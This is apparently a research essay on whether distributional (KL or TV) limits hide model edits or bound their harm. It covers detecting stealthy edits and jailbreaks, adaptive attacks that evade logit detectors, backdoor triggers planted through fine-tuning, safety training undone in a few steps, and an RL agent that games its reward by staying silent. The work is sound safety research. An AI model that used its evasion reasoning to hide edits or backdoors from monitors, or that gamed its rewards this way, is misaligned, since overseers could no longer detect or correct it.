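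*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε as on the order of (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − ε)), where TV is the total variation distance. For a TV of 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.9, that is about 230 samples, up to a constant factor. Halving TV quadruples the number.

Some edits can be detected with far fewer samples. Suppose an edit changes one response in ten by inserting a phrase that the reference model never writes. TV is again 0.1, but a single appearance of the phrase reveals the edit, and an observer has a 90% chance of seeing it within 22 responses. The KL divergence is only 0.105 nats per response with the reference distribution first, but it is infinite with the edited distribution first, so an adversary who wants to stay hidden would do better to limit the latter.

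### The 2023 dispute was about sample size

Researchers first derived these bounds for a different problem, telling human writing from language-model text. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection will get harder as models improve. If the TV is below 0.2, no detector's AUROC can reach 0.7, and an AUROC above 0.9 requires a TV above 0.5. A plagiarism checker can catch 90% of machine text with a 1% false-alarm rate only if the TV is at least 0.89.

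They compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with web text as evidence that the total variation (TV) distance is shrinking, and the estimated distance fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of groups. This discards most of the differences between texts, so the true distances must be larger than the estimates, but the downward trend may well be real.

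Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the inequality but objected to applying it to a single text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. Even if TV is small for one post, TV for n independent posts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. At a TV of 0.1, the bound for one post is about 0.6, and enough posts will bring it arbitrarily close to 1. When posts resemble one another, each new one adds less evidence, so Chakraborty and colleagues derive a larger sample requirement.

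Their experiments support the same conclusion, but less strongly than the theory does. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Under the normal model above, doubling the evidence would raise 73% only to about 81%. They made the pairs from a pool of 500 passages per source, so some test passages may have also appeared in the training data. They also estimated that the best detector's AUROC rises from 58% to 97% as the word sequences it uses lengthen from one word to six. But in samples of this size almost every six-word sequence appears only once, so even two sets of human passages would look almost completely different. More convincingly, ready-made detectors improved from around 50% to around 90% on longer texts. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered their scores by about 15 points, but they still improved with length.

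An edit that stays within a small total variation (TV) distance of the original distribution is hard to detect from a single response, but an observer can detect it if they collect enough independent responses and know what to compare them with.

### One text from an unknown source

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, points out that a university marking an essay has only one text, for which the 1/TV² result gives no useful guarantee, and usually doesn't know how the student writes. The 2023 papers assumed a single known distribution of human text, but a marker must allow for each student's style.

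Suppose a university limits every student's risk of a false accusation to 1%, and one student's writing is within a total variation (TV) distance of 0.05 of the machine's. The detector can then catch at most 1% + 5% = 6% of machine-written essays, because catching more would push that student's risk above 1%. Garland also calculates what happens without this limit. If 10% of students write that much like the machine and the detector catches 80% of machine-written essays, it must falsely accuse at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of all students on average, or 750 in a university of 10,000. Nobody has measured these overlaps directly, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off and don't predict any real university's error rate.

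The same reasoning applies to edited models. Someone who finds a text online doesn't know which model wrote it, with what instructions or at what temperature. If the observer must avoid false alarms on every legitimate combination of these, the edited output only has to be close to what one of them produces. It could be far from its own reference model and still pass as the ordinary output of another.

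### An observer with a copy of the reference model

An observer who has the reference model avoids much of this uncertainty, because they can compute the probability the model assigns to a text or draw as many samples from the model as they need. If they also have the edited model, the best possible test is to compare the text's probability under each. Without the edited model, they have to look for any departure from the reference, which generally takes more data.

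Knowing the prompt helps an observer even more when the system always picks the most likely token, because the reference and edited models then each produce one fixed text per prompt. These either match or differ, so TV is 0 or 1 and a single mismatch can expose the edit. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Token-DiFR, a method of this kind that compares a service's tokens with those of a trusted copy run at temperature 0 or with the same random seed. The observer still has to allow for numerical noise, because Wu and Xu found that a different number format alone can change the top token.

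### Testing a service for changes

Most users can't obtain a copy of a commercial model, but they can query it today and again next week and compare the answers. They have some reason to, because in 2025 the version of Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt three times, and xAI blamed two of these changes on rogue employees.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare features of the finished text, such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They generated 2,000 fictional reviews, 1,200 news stories and 1,200 tweets with each of five OpenAI models. They then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of texts in two samples that score below each possible value and finds the largest gap. With 2,000 texts in each sample, a gap of about 4.3 percentage points is significant at the 5% level, though testing many features at once requires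 a stricter level. The method could distinguish the models. It should also work well against an attack they describe, in which text hidden in a prompt makes all the answers slightly more positive although each one looks normal. A limit on how far each response can move from the original would allow this edit, and only a comparison of many responses would reveal it.

Generating thousands of texts every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one token per request, for services that report log-probabilities for the top candidates. The test sends the single letter "x" ten times before and ten times after a possible change. It averages each candidate's log-probability in each group of ten, then checks whether the averages differ by more than they would if the 20 replies were randomly shuffled between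 the groups. Log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests because server load and hardware affect the arithmetic, but this noise is much smaller than the noise from sampling tokens.

Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities. The 2026 method, B3IT, doesn't need them. It looks for short prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost exactly tied. To find them, it sends many candidate prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then records 50 replies to each chosen prompt and later checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

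| | Log-probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer reads | Log-probabilities for one token | The token alone |
| Size of one test | 10 replies before, 10 after | 3 new replies to each of 5 prompts, against 50 earlier ones |
| Test models | 5, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters | 9, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters |
| Average AUROC | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cost at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | $2.20 |
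| Smallest fine-tuning change tested | One step, detected | One step, AUROC 0.87 |

The costs are closer than they look. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours, while the $2.20 pays for a full B3IT test every hour. Collecting ten replies an hour for log-probability tracking would cost about $1.40 a year.

Both methods are far more sensitive than comparing longer answers. In the 2025 tests, a method that compared 50-token answers to 25 prompts had an average AUROC of 0.670 and would cost $146 a year. It reached 0.9 only when half of a model's weights were missing, whereas log-probability tracking reached 0.9 with about 0.1% missing. A test based on algebra questions scored 0.878 at $332 a year. All the 2025 methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

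B3IT also checked 53 live services daily for 23 days and flagged eight lasting changes. For one of the eight, Together AI's changelog confirmed that the company had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different one of 14 billion parameters. These alarms don't identify the cause of a change, which can also be a new graphics card or software version.

### Why a nearly tied prompt is so revealing

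The theory behind B3IT shows a weakness in distributional limits. If two tokens are tied at 50% each and an edit raises one logit by 0.02, that token's probability at temperature 1 rises to 50.5%. The divergence is 0.00005 nats, within the first example's limit of 0.0001 nats per token. By the 1/TV² rule, detecting the change takes tens of thousands of tokens.

Lowering the temperature to 0.01 multiplies the difference between the logits by 100, which raises the favoured token's probability to 88% and the divergence to 0.33 nats. If the observer collects 15 replies, one of the two tokens will appear at least 11 times in 97% of tests on the edited model, but in only 12% of tests on the unedited one. The observer has made the same edit easier to detect by choosing a better prompt and temperature.

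When a prompt has no tie, however, one token takes all the probability as the temperature approaches 0, and a small edit doesn't change the output. The observer therefore has to find tied prompts. In theory exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and server noise produce many that are close enough to work. A search of up to 2,000 one-token prompts found at least one on 76% of 131 live services, or 78% when the search included services that always reason before answering.

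Using several prompts reduces false alarms. If the model hasn't changed, three replies to a tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is one in 1,024.

A distributional limit therefore hides an edit from repeated testing only if it holds for the prompts and temperatures the observer chooses. An adversary who expects the one-letter prompt "x" could add it to the text on which the attack penalises divergence. B3IT's prompts would be harder to anticipate, because they differ from model to model and the observer can keep them secret. These benchmarks cover ordinary fine-tuning, missing weights and random noise, but not deliberate attempts to hide a change. Neither test would detect a jailbreak in someone else's prompt, since that leaves the service itself unchanged.

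### Why fluency gives no such guarantee

A limit on total variation distance (TV) bounds how well any detector can perform, while a fluency requirement constrains only detectors that score fluency. Suppose an edit makes a shopping assistant recommend one brand of phone in every reply, in natural sentences, when the reference model names that brand in 2% of replies. Perplexity may hardly change. But a program that searches for the brand name flags every edited reply and only 2% of reference replies, so its AUROC is 0.99 and TV is at least 0.98.

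Sadasivan and colleagues had a small Llama 2 model rewrite a larger model's text five times in a row. In a separate study of the small model's paraphrases, people rated 88% of them highly for grammar and quality. At a 1% false-positive rate, the rewriting cut one watermark detector's detection rate from 98.8% to 26.4%. The rate fell from 99.2% to 47.6% for a detector based on the text's likelihood, and from 64.8% to 52.4% for a trained classifier. The rewritten text was equally fluent in all three tests, so fluency can't explain why detection fell by such different amounts.

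On the input side, perplexity filters miss many readable jailbreaks, but other signals can reveal them. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, look at how the model is about to answer instead of how the prompt reads. They noticed that under attack the model is usually less certain about its first token, with more candidates sharing the probability. Their detector takes the negative log-probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each of the first five output positions and passes these 250 numbers to a simple classifier. It needs a single pass through the model, while several rival defences need ten. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks that each method flagged, in percent:

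| Model and attack | Perplexity filter | Logit detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GCG | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, AutoDAN | 0 | 100 |
| Vicuna 13B, GCG | 75.3 | 99.0 |
| Vicuna 13B, AutoDAN | 0 | 95.8 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAIR | 100 | 79.3 |
| Vicuna 13B, PAP (persuasive rewording) | 0 | 84.0 |

The perplexity filter missed every AutoDAN and PAP prompt but caught every PAIR prompt. The PAIR result is odd, since those prompts are readable and Boreiko and colleagues' filter let nearly all of them through. The logit detector raised false alarms on at most 0.25% of harmless prompts for Llama 2 but on about 12% for Vicuna. On GPT-4, using only the top five tokens, it caught 85% of attacks with a 9.5% false alarm rate, though that test used just 40 attack prompts.

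The detector depends heavily on its training examples. On Vicuna, a version trained only on GCG caught no AutoDAN prompts, and one trained only on AutoDAN caught no GCG prompts. A version trained on PAIR, however, caught 84% of PAP prompts. When Vicuna received coding tasks, which were absent from the training data, the detector flagged 67.6% of them as attacks. Adding 200 examples to the training data reduced that to 8.6%.

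A defense can also make the prompt's fluency irrelevant by checking the model's answer. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) found that Llama Guard 3, a classifier that checks outputs for harmful content, blocked fluent and non-fluent attacks at similar rates, between 52% and 56%.

### An attack that tried to look normal to the logit detector

Candogan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the change in the logits. They modified GCG to penalize KL divergence between the attacked model's output distribution and the average distribution over harmless prompts. On Llama 2, the ordinary attack usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps. With the penalty, it never succeeded within 500 steps on any harmful request they tried. The attack loss, which is lower for a stronger attack, ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 with the penalty and from 0.2 to 2.8 without it.

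They suggest that the two aims conflict, because a harmful answer is unnatural for a model trained to refuse. The experiment supports this for one attack on one small model, but the penalty was a poor match for the detector. Individual harmless prompts diverged from the average by 0.03 to 0.62 nats, and the ordinary attack already diverged by only 0.2 to 0.5. The penalty therefore targeted a distance that was already normal, while the classifier relied on other patterns in the logits. A better adaptive attack would penalise the classifier's own score, so a failure after 500 steps with a different penalty is weak evidence that this detector would withstand one.

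## Does staying close to the original distribution limit the harm?

Limiting how far an edit can shift the output distribution does limit the harm it can add, but this protects least against rare outputs, which are often the most worrying ones. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million responses. An edit that shifts the distribution by only 0.08 nats can raise that to once in a hundred. The limit is also measured from the reference model, so it doesn't reduce any harm already present in that model's outputs.

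### How much harm a KL limit lets in

Harmful output is an event, namely the set of responses that someone would judge harmful. Total variation and Pinsker's inequality therefore limit harm in the same way as they limit detection:

P(harm, edited) ≤ P(harm, reference) + √(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats per response, the probability of harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points, however we define harm.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) applies this reasoning to companies that fine-tune a model on examples their customers upload. Its theorem bounds the fine-tuned model's harm rate by the reference model's rate, plus √(2 KL), plus the miss rate of a guardrail (a separate classifier that labels text safe or unsafe). The KL term is averaged over prompts. The theorem is looser than it needs to be, because Pinsker's inequality gives a bound with √(KL/2), which is half of √(2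 KL), and without the guardrail term.

The guardrail matters more in the training method, where it scores each stretch of a training response. The model learns to imitate the stretches the guardrail rates as safe, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model on the others. After ordinary fine-tuning on entirely harmful data, Llama-3.2-1B gave safe answers to 3.3% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. With the new method, the figure was 89.4%, close to the original model's 90.2%.

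### The exact price of a rare output

Pinsker's inequality is very loose for rare events, and an exact formula exists. Suppose an edit raises the probability of harmful output from p to q. The cheapest way is to scale all harmful responses by one factor and all other responses by another, as in the reweighting formula. It costs:

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

No edit can do it for less, because sorting responses into two groups never increases the divergence. If p is one in a million, the costs are:

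| Probability of harm after the edit | Smallest KL, nats | Per token, over 500 tokens | Pinsker's ceiling at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0059 | 0.00001 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.082 | 0.00016 | 20% |
| 10% | 1.06 | 0.0021 | 73% |
| 50% | 6.21 | 0.012 | 100% |
| Almost 100% | 13.8 | 0.028 | 100% |

The edit in the second row makes harm ten thousand times as likely, yet per token it moves the distribution less than the change of number format that Wu and Xu tested. Even a limit of 0.03 nats per token allows a total of 15 nats over 500 tokens, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain.

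These costs put the edited distribution first. With the reference first, the rise to 1% costs only 0.010 nats.

The formula can also be used in reverse to bound the probability of harm more tightly than Pinsker's inequality does, but only if p is known. With a limit of 0.02 nats and p at one in a million, that probability can't exceed 0.29%, while Pinsker's inequality allows up to 10%.

### What the divergence leaves out

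KL divergence depends only on probabilities, not on meaning. If a model states the correct dose of a medicine 98% of the time and a dangerous one 1% of the time, forcing the dangerous dose adds 4.6 nats, the same as forcing any harmless word with a 1% probability. Averaged over a 500-token answer, that is 0.009 nats per token. Deleting a "not" can add just as little.

A limit on the average divergence from the original distribution across prompts is especially weak against backdoors. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and another 100 that contained a trigger phrase and were paired with harmful answers. This raised the share of harmful requests with the trigger that the model answered harmfully from 1.7% to 90.9%. Without the trigger, the share after fine-tuning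 was 7.6%.

Going from 1.7% to 90.9% takes at least 3.4 nats by the two-outcome formula. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, those prompts may add as little as 0.00034 nats to the average. Pinsker's bound on *average* harm still holds, but it doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger and can put it in every prompt.

The reference model may also be unsafe. Qi and colleagues tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful requests. Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma to 85.4%. An edit with zero divergence from either model would be just as harmful as the original.

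### When severity has no ceiling

So far we have treated each response as either harmful or harmless. If each response instead causes a loss between 0 and M, the average loss can rise by at most M√(KL/2). This bound no longer applies if the loss has no maximum.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how badly this can go. They study models trained to score highly on a reward learned from human judgments, with a KL penalty for leaving the original model. The learned reward is the true value of a response plus an error. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.)

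The result depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. For such a reward, the proof uses a new distribution that raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. This adds about c or more to the average reward, because an event with probability c/t now brings at least t. As t grows with c fixed, the KL divergence from the original distribution shrinks to zero.

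We can see the difference by taking c = 10 and comparing a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with an exponential one:

| Threshold t | Probability after the edit | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the exponential tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by at least about 10. With the heavy tail, this takes almost no KL if the threshold is large enough, but with the exponential tail it takes about 10 nats at any threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that when the tail is light, a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the possible gain vanishes as KL goes to zero.

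It follows that if errors make the learned reward heavy-tailed while true value is light-tailed, some policies get unlimited reward with almost no divergence from the original model and are no more useful than it. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieved nothing, not that it caused a disaster. The same mathematics applies to any number attached to a response, so if the severity of harm is heavy-tailed, an adversary can raise its average without limit inside any KL ball.

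These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence grow together. They also prove that if true value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true value. Independence probably fails in practice, which they suggest explains why earlier experiments found quality falling when training optimized a learned reward too heavily.

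They tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using random tokens on both and text from a chat model on the larger, 7-billion-parameter one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search on the larger model also found no strings that scored high enough to be useful to an optimiser. Producing the best string 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original distribution and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, but it can create another problem if the real stakes are unbounded. If a trading program's rewards are clipped, for example, it is penalised no more for a huge loss than for one that just reaches the limit.

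### Close to an imitation of someone trustworthy

People often keep a system close to a reference model because they trust the humans the model learned to imitate, not the model itself. They hope the system will then behave like those humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to the model may not ensure this.

Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and an imitation of them takes it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the people to the imitation is only 0.005 nats. A system that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two small divergences can add up to a large one.

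Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. The variant's program is Δ bits longer, but both fit the data so far equally well, so the imitator must give the variant at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.

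A system that behaves like the twins after the event therefore accumulates at most about Δ ln 2 nats of divergence, however long it continues. If Δ were 30 bits (an invented figure), the total would be at most about 21 nats. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Real language models are not ideal imitators, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play a teacher in a chat. Mixtral-8x7B played the student, and the agent earned reward when a classifier rated the student's tone as positive. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the agent's architecture capped its total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per 256-token transcript.

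With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the rest. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 preferred the unedited model's transcripts in 88.7% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 84.7% of comparisons with the 10-nat agent.

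Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. Longer transcripts with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token. The agent's behaviour was rude rather than dangerous, and the experiment didn't test the theoretical claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

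One proposal is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks a human for help. If one of those hypotheses is true, any system within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a practical scale.

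### Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens

The silent teacher could use its budget early because the opening determined how the rest of the conversation went. The opening plays a similar role in refusals. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence between the safety-trained and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of harmful answers. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

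A few words of refusal are enough to make even a base model look safe. Starting each answer with a short apology and refusal cut the harmful rate from 68.6% to 2.1% on base Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% on base Gemma. Safety training can therefore get most of its measured benefit by changing only the opening of an answer.

The same shortcut makes that training easy to undo. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time when 40 tokens were. Six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the model's rate of harmful output from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

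Almost all of an edit's KL divergence may therefore come from its opening. If a safety-trained model begins to comply once in 1,000 responses, forcing that beginning adds 6.9 nats. The continuation adds little, because the model's later predictions already resemble those of the unsafe base model. Averaged over 500 tokens, the whole edit comes to about 0.014 nats per token.

Qi and colleagues therefore tried a fine-tuning objective that keeps the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the safety-trained model and constrains later tokens much less. On Llama, it cut the rate of harmful responses after fine-tuning on harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%, and the rate with the backdoor trigger from 90.9% to 10.9%. It mostly preserved what the model learned from ordinary data, although accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 41.7% to 37.4%.

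Five tokens may be too few. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* tested the same objective on Llama-3.2-1B with entirely harmful training data, and the model gave safe answers to only 51.5% of AdvBench requests. Harmful examples with a longer harmless opening also got around the objective.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for the pattern. Once a response begins as a refusal, a language model tends to continue refusing, so training has little to correct at later positions. The gradients there are small, and the weight updates mainly affect early tokens.

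Training can, however, make a model safer beyond the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. This cut the harmful rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when responses were started with five harmful tokens, though the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens. Across three models, its staged method averaged 9.0 on this measure between positions 20 and 100, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training.

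*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports high divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety-related prompts and little divergence on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, and its own design moves the divergence into an assessment phase that ends in an explicit decision about how to respond. Where an edit can use less of its divergence budget therefore depends on how developers trained the model. A large divergence doesn't prove that training made a model safer, because KL doesn't measure whether a change improves safety.

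### Capping the largest ratio

A different limit closes most of these gaps. Instead of the average log-ratio between the two distributions, it caps the largest one, so that no response becomes more than eᵏ times as likely as under the reference model. Adding up the harmful responses gives:

P(harm, edited) ≤ eᵏ × P(harm, reference)

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use this bound to limit copying. If harm has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution, a ratio cap of 6.9 nats (a factor of 1,000) keeps it at or below 0.1%, while a KL limit of 6.9 nats lets it reach 55%.

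Vyas and colleagues show that a KL limit gives nearly the same protection if the log-ratio is almost constant across the edited model's responses. Otherwise, their bound has an extra term, δ, which is the probability that the log-ratio is far from its average. In the edit that raised harm to 1% for 0.08 nats, δ is at least 1%, so the extra term is at least as large as the harm.

The cap applies to every set of responses, including the set of answers with a wrong dose. It also limits average severity, even with a heavy tail, because multiplying every probability by at most eᵏ multiplies the average by at most eᵏ. If the cap holds for each prompt separately, it also covers rare prompts that trigger a backdoor, which a cap on the average over prompts could miss. An unsafe reference remains a problem, since a thousand times a harm rate of 68.6% is above 100% and so sets no limit.

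Enforcing the cap one token at a time is impractical. If a 500-token response may become at most 1,000 times as likely as it was originally, each token's probability can rise by only 1.4%. Limiting every logit change to 0.0069 would guarantee this, but in Wu and Xu's tests, changing the number format alone moved some logits much further.

Vyas and colleagues check whole outputs instead. Their program draws an output from the full model, compares its probability under that model with its probability under the safe models, and draws again if the full model's probability is too many times higher. In a test on small images with a cap of 500 bits (a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰), the program rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it accepted copied either of the two protected images.

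A cap of 500 bits, which lets an output become up to 2⁵⁰⁰ times more likely, can still be a meaningful limit for copyright because, by one estimate, a model that has never seen a particular image would reproduce it exactly with a probability far below 2^−7000. But a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance has a probability of about 2^−20, so the same cap would allow the model to give it every time. An adversary who runs the system has no reason to obey any cap, so somebody else has to enforce it.

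### Using agreement between models

A ratio cap needs a safe reference. For copyright, Vyas and colleagues build one by splitting the training data so that each protected work appears in only one half. They train a model on each half and give every output a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities. No event is then more than 1/(1 − TV) times as likely as under the model that never saw the work, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models.

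In their example, each of two models reproduces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise draws from a shared distribution. Each model gives the other's memorised text a probability of zero, so the combined model never produces either text.

They also tested the method on small language models, applying it one token at a time. The larger one, with 350 million parameters, had an average bound of 0.228 bits per token and predicted text slightly better than the two models it combined. Over 500 tokens, though, that adds up to 114 bits, or a factor of 2¹¹⁴. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet the formal definition and still let users extract exact copies, and notes that the definition guarantees nothing across many prompts.

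Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend the idea to several models, some of which may be malicious. The user doesn't have to know which ones are safe, only how many, s. The procedure is:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute that response's probability under every model.
3. Accept it with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them.
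4. If the response fails, try again, up to R times, and then decline to answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the three models assign a response probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012, it passes 95% of the time. If the third model assigns a much higher probability than the other two, so that the values are 0.010, 0.012 and 0.5, the response passes 6% of the time. A response to which both safe models assign zero probability never passes.

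Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of harm, the probability of harmful output with R rounds is at most R times the average for the safest s models. More rounds mean fewer refusals but a weaker bound. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones, the chance of getting no answer is at most 0.9ᴿ. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, so the bound on harm is 44 times the safe models' average.

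One test of consensus sampling used images that secretly encoded a credit card number. One of three sources produced such images, so picking a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none over 30 prompts, whether it ran for one, two, three or four rounds. The share of prompts with no answer fell from 37% to zero as the number of rounds increased. The test was deliberately easy, because the malicious source gave zero probability to everything except its own image.

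The approach suits backdoors better than jailbreaks. To defeat it with a backdoor, an adversary would have to plant the same one in the weights of more than k − s of the k models, but some jailbreak prompts work on many models at once. Long answers are also a problem, because even two harmless language models may rarely assign similar probabilities to the same long text. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so it weakens with repeated use.

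*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step. When every round fails, its algorithm randomly either declines to answer or returns one of the rejected responses that came closest to passing. This produces more answers, but the proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't cover responses that failed the test.

### Measuring how likely harm was to begin with

To calculate a numerical limit on harm from a ratio cap or the exact KL formula, we need the reference model's own probability of harm, and sampling is a slow way to estimate it. If none of n sampled responses is harmful, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval has an upper end of 1 − 0.025^(1/n). After 1,000 harmless responses, that is 0.37%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3.7 million harmless responses to the same prompt.

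Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer that is certain to hold. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a token with a known probability. Their program explores branches that are fairly likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful example answers. When a safety checker flags a partial answer, the program adds that branch's probability to a total. Because the branches don't overlap, the total can't exceed the true probability, even if the activations are a poor guide.

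The experiments used Phi-4 and Llama-3.2-3B, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful output and gave upper bounds of 4% to 28% on its probability. The tree search gave lower bounds between zero and 1.3 in a million, depending on the prompt and the temperature. In one experiment, it found a single unlikely token that led the model into harmful output whenever it appeared, and an edit could exploit such a token.

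A lower bound on the probability of harm also gives an upper bound on how far an adversary must move from the original distribution to make harm almost certain. If the lower bound is 1.3 in a million, the required divergence is at most 13.5 nats, or about 0.11 nats per token over the 128-token answers in these tests. Both bounds depend on how well the checker identifies harm, and in most of the experiments it only looked for words from a short list.

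Lower bounds can show that a model is unsafe, but they can't certify that it is safe. For the prompt with the highest lower bound, sampling gave an upper bound of 10%. A ratio cap of 1,000 would limit the edited model's probability of harm to 0.13% if the true probability equals the lower bound, but would guarantee nothing if it equals the upper bound.
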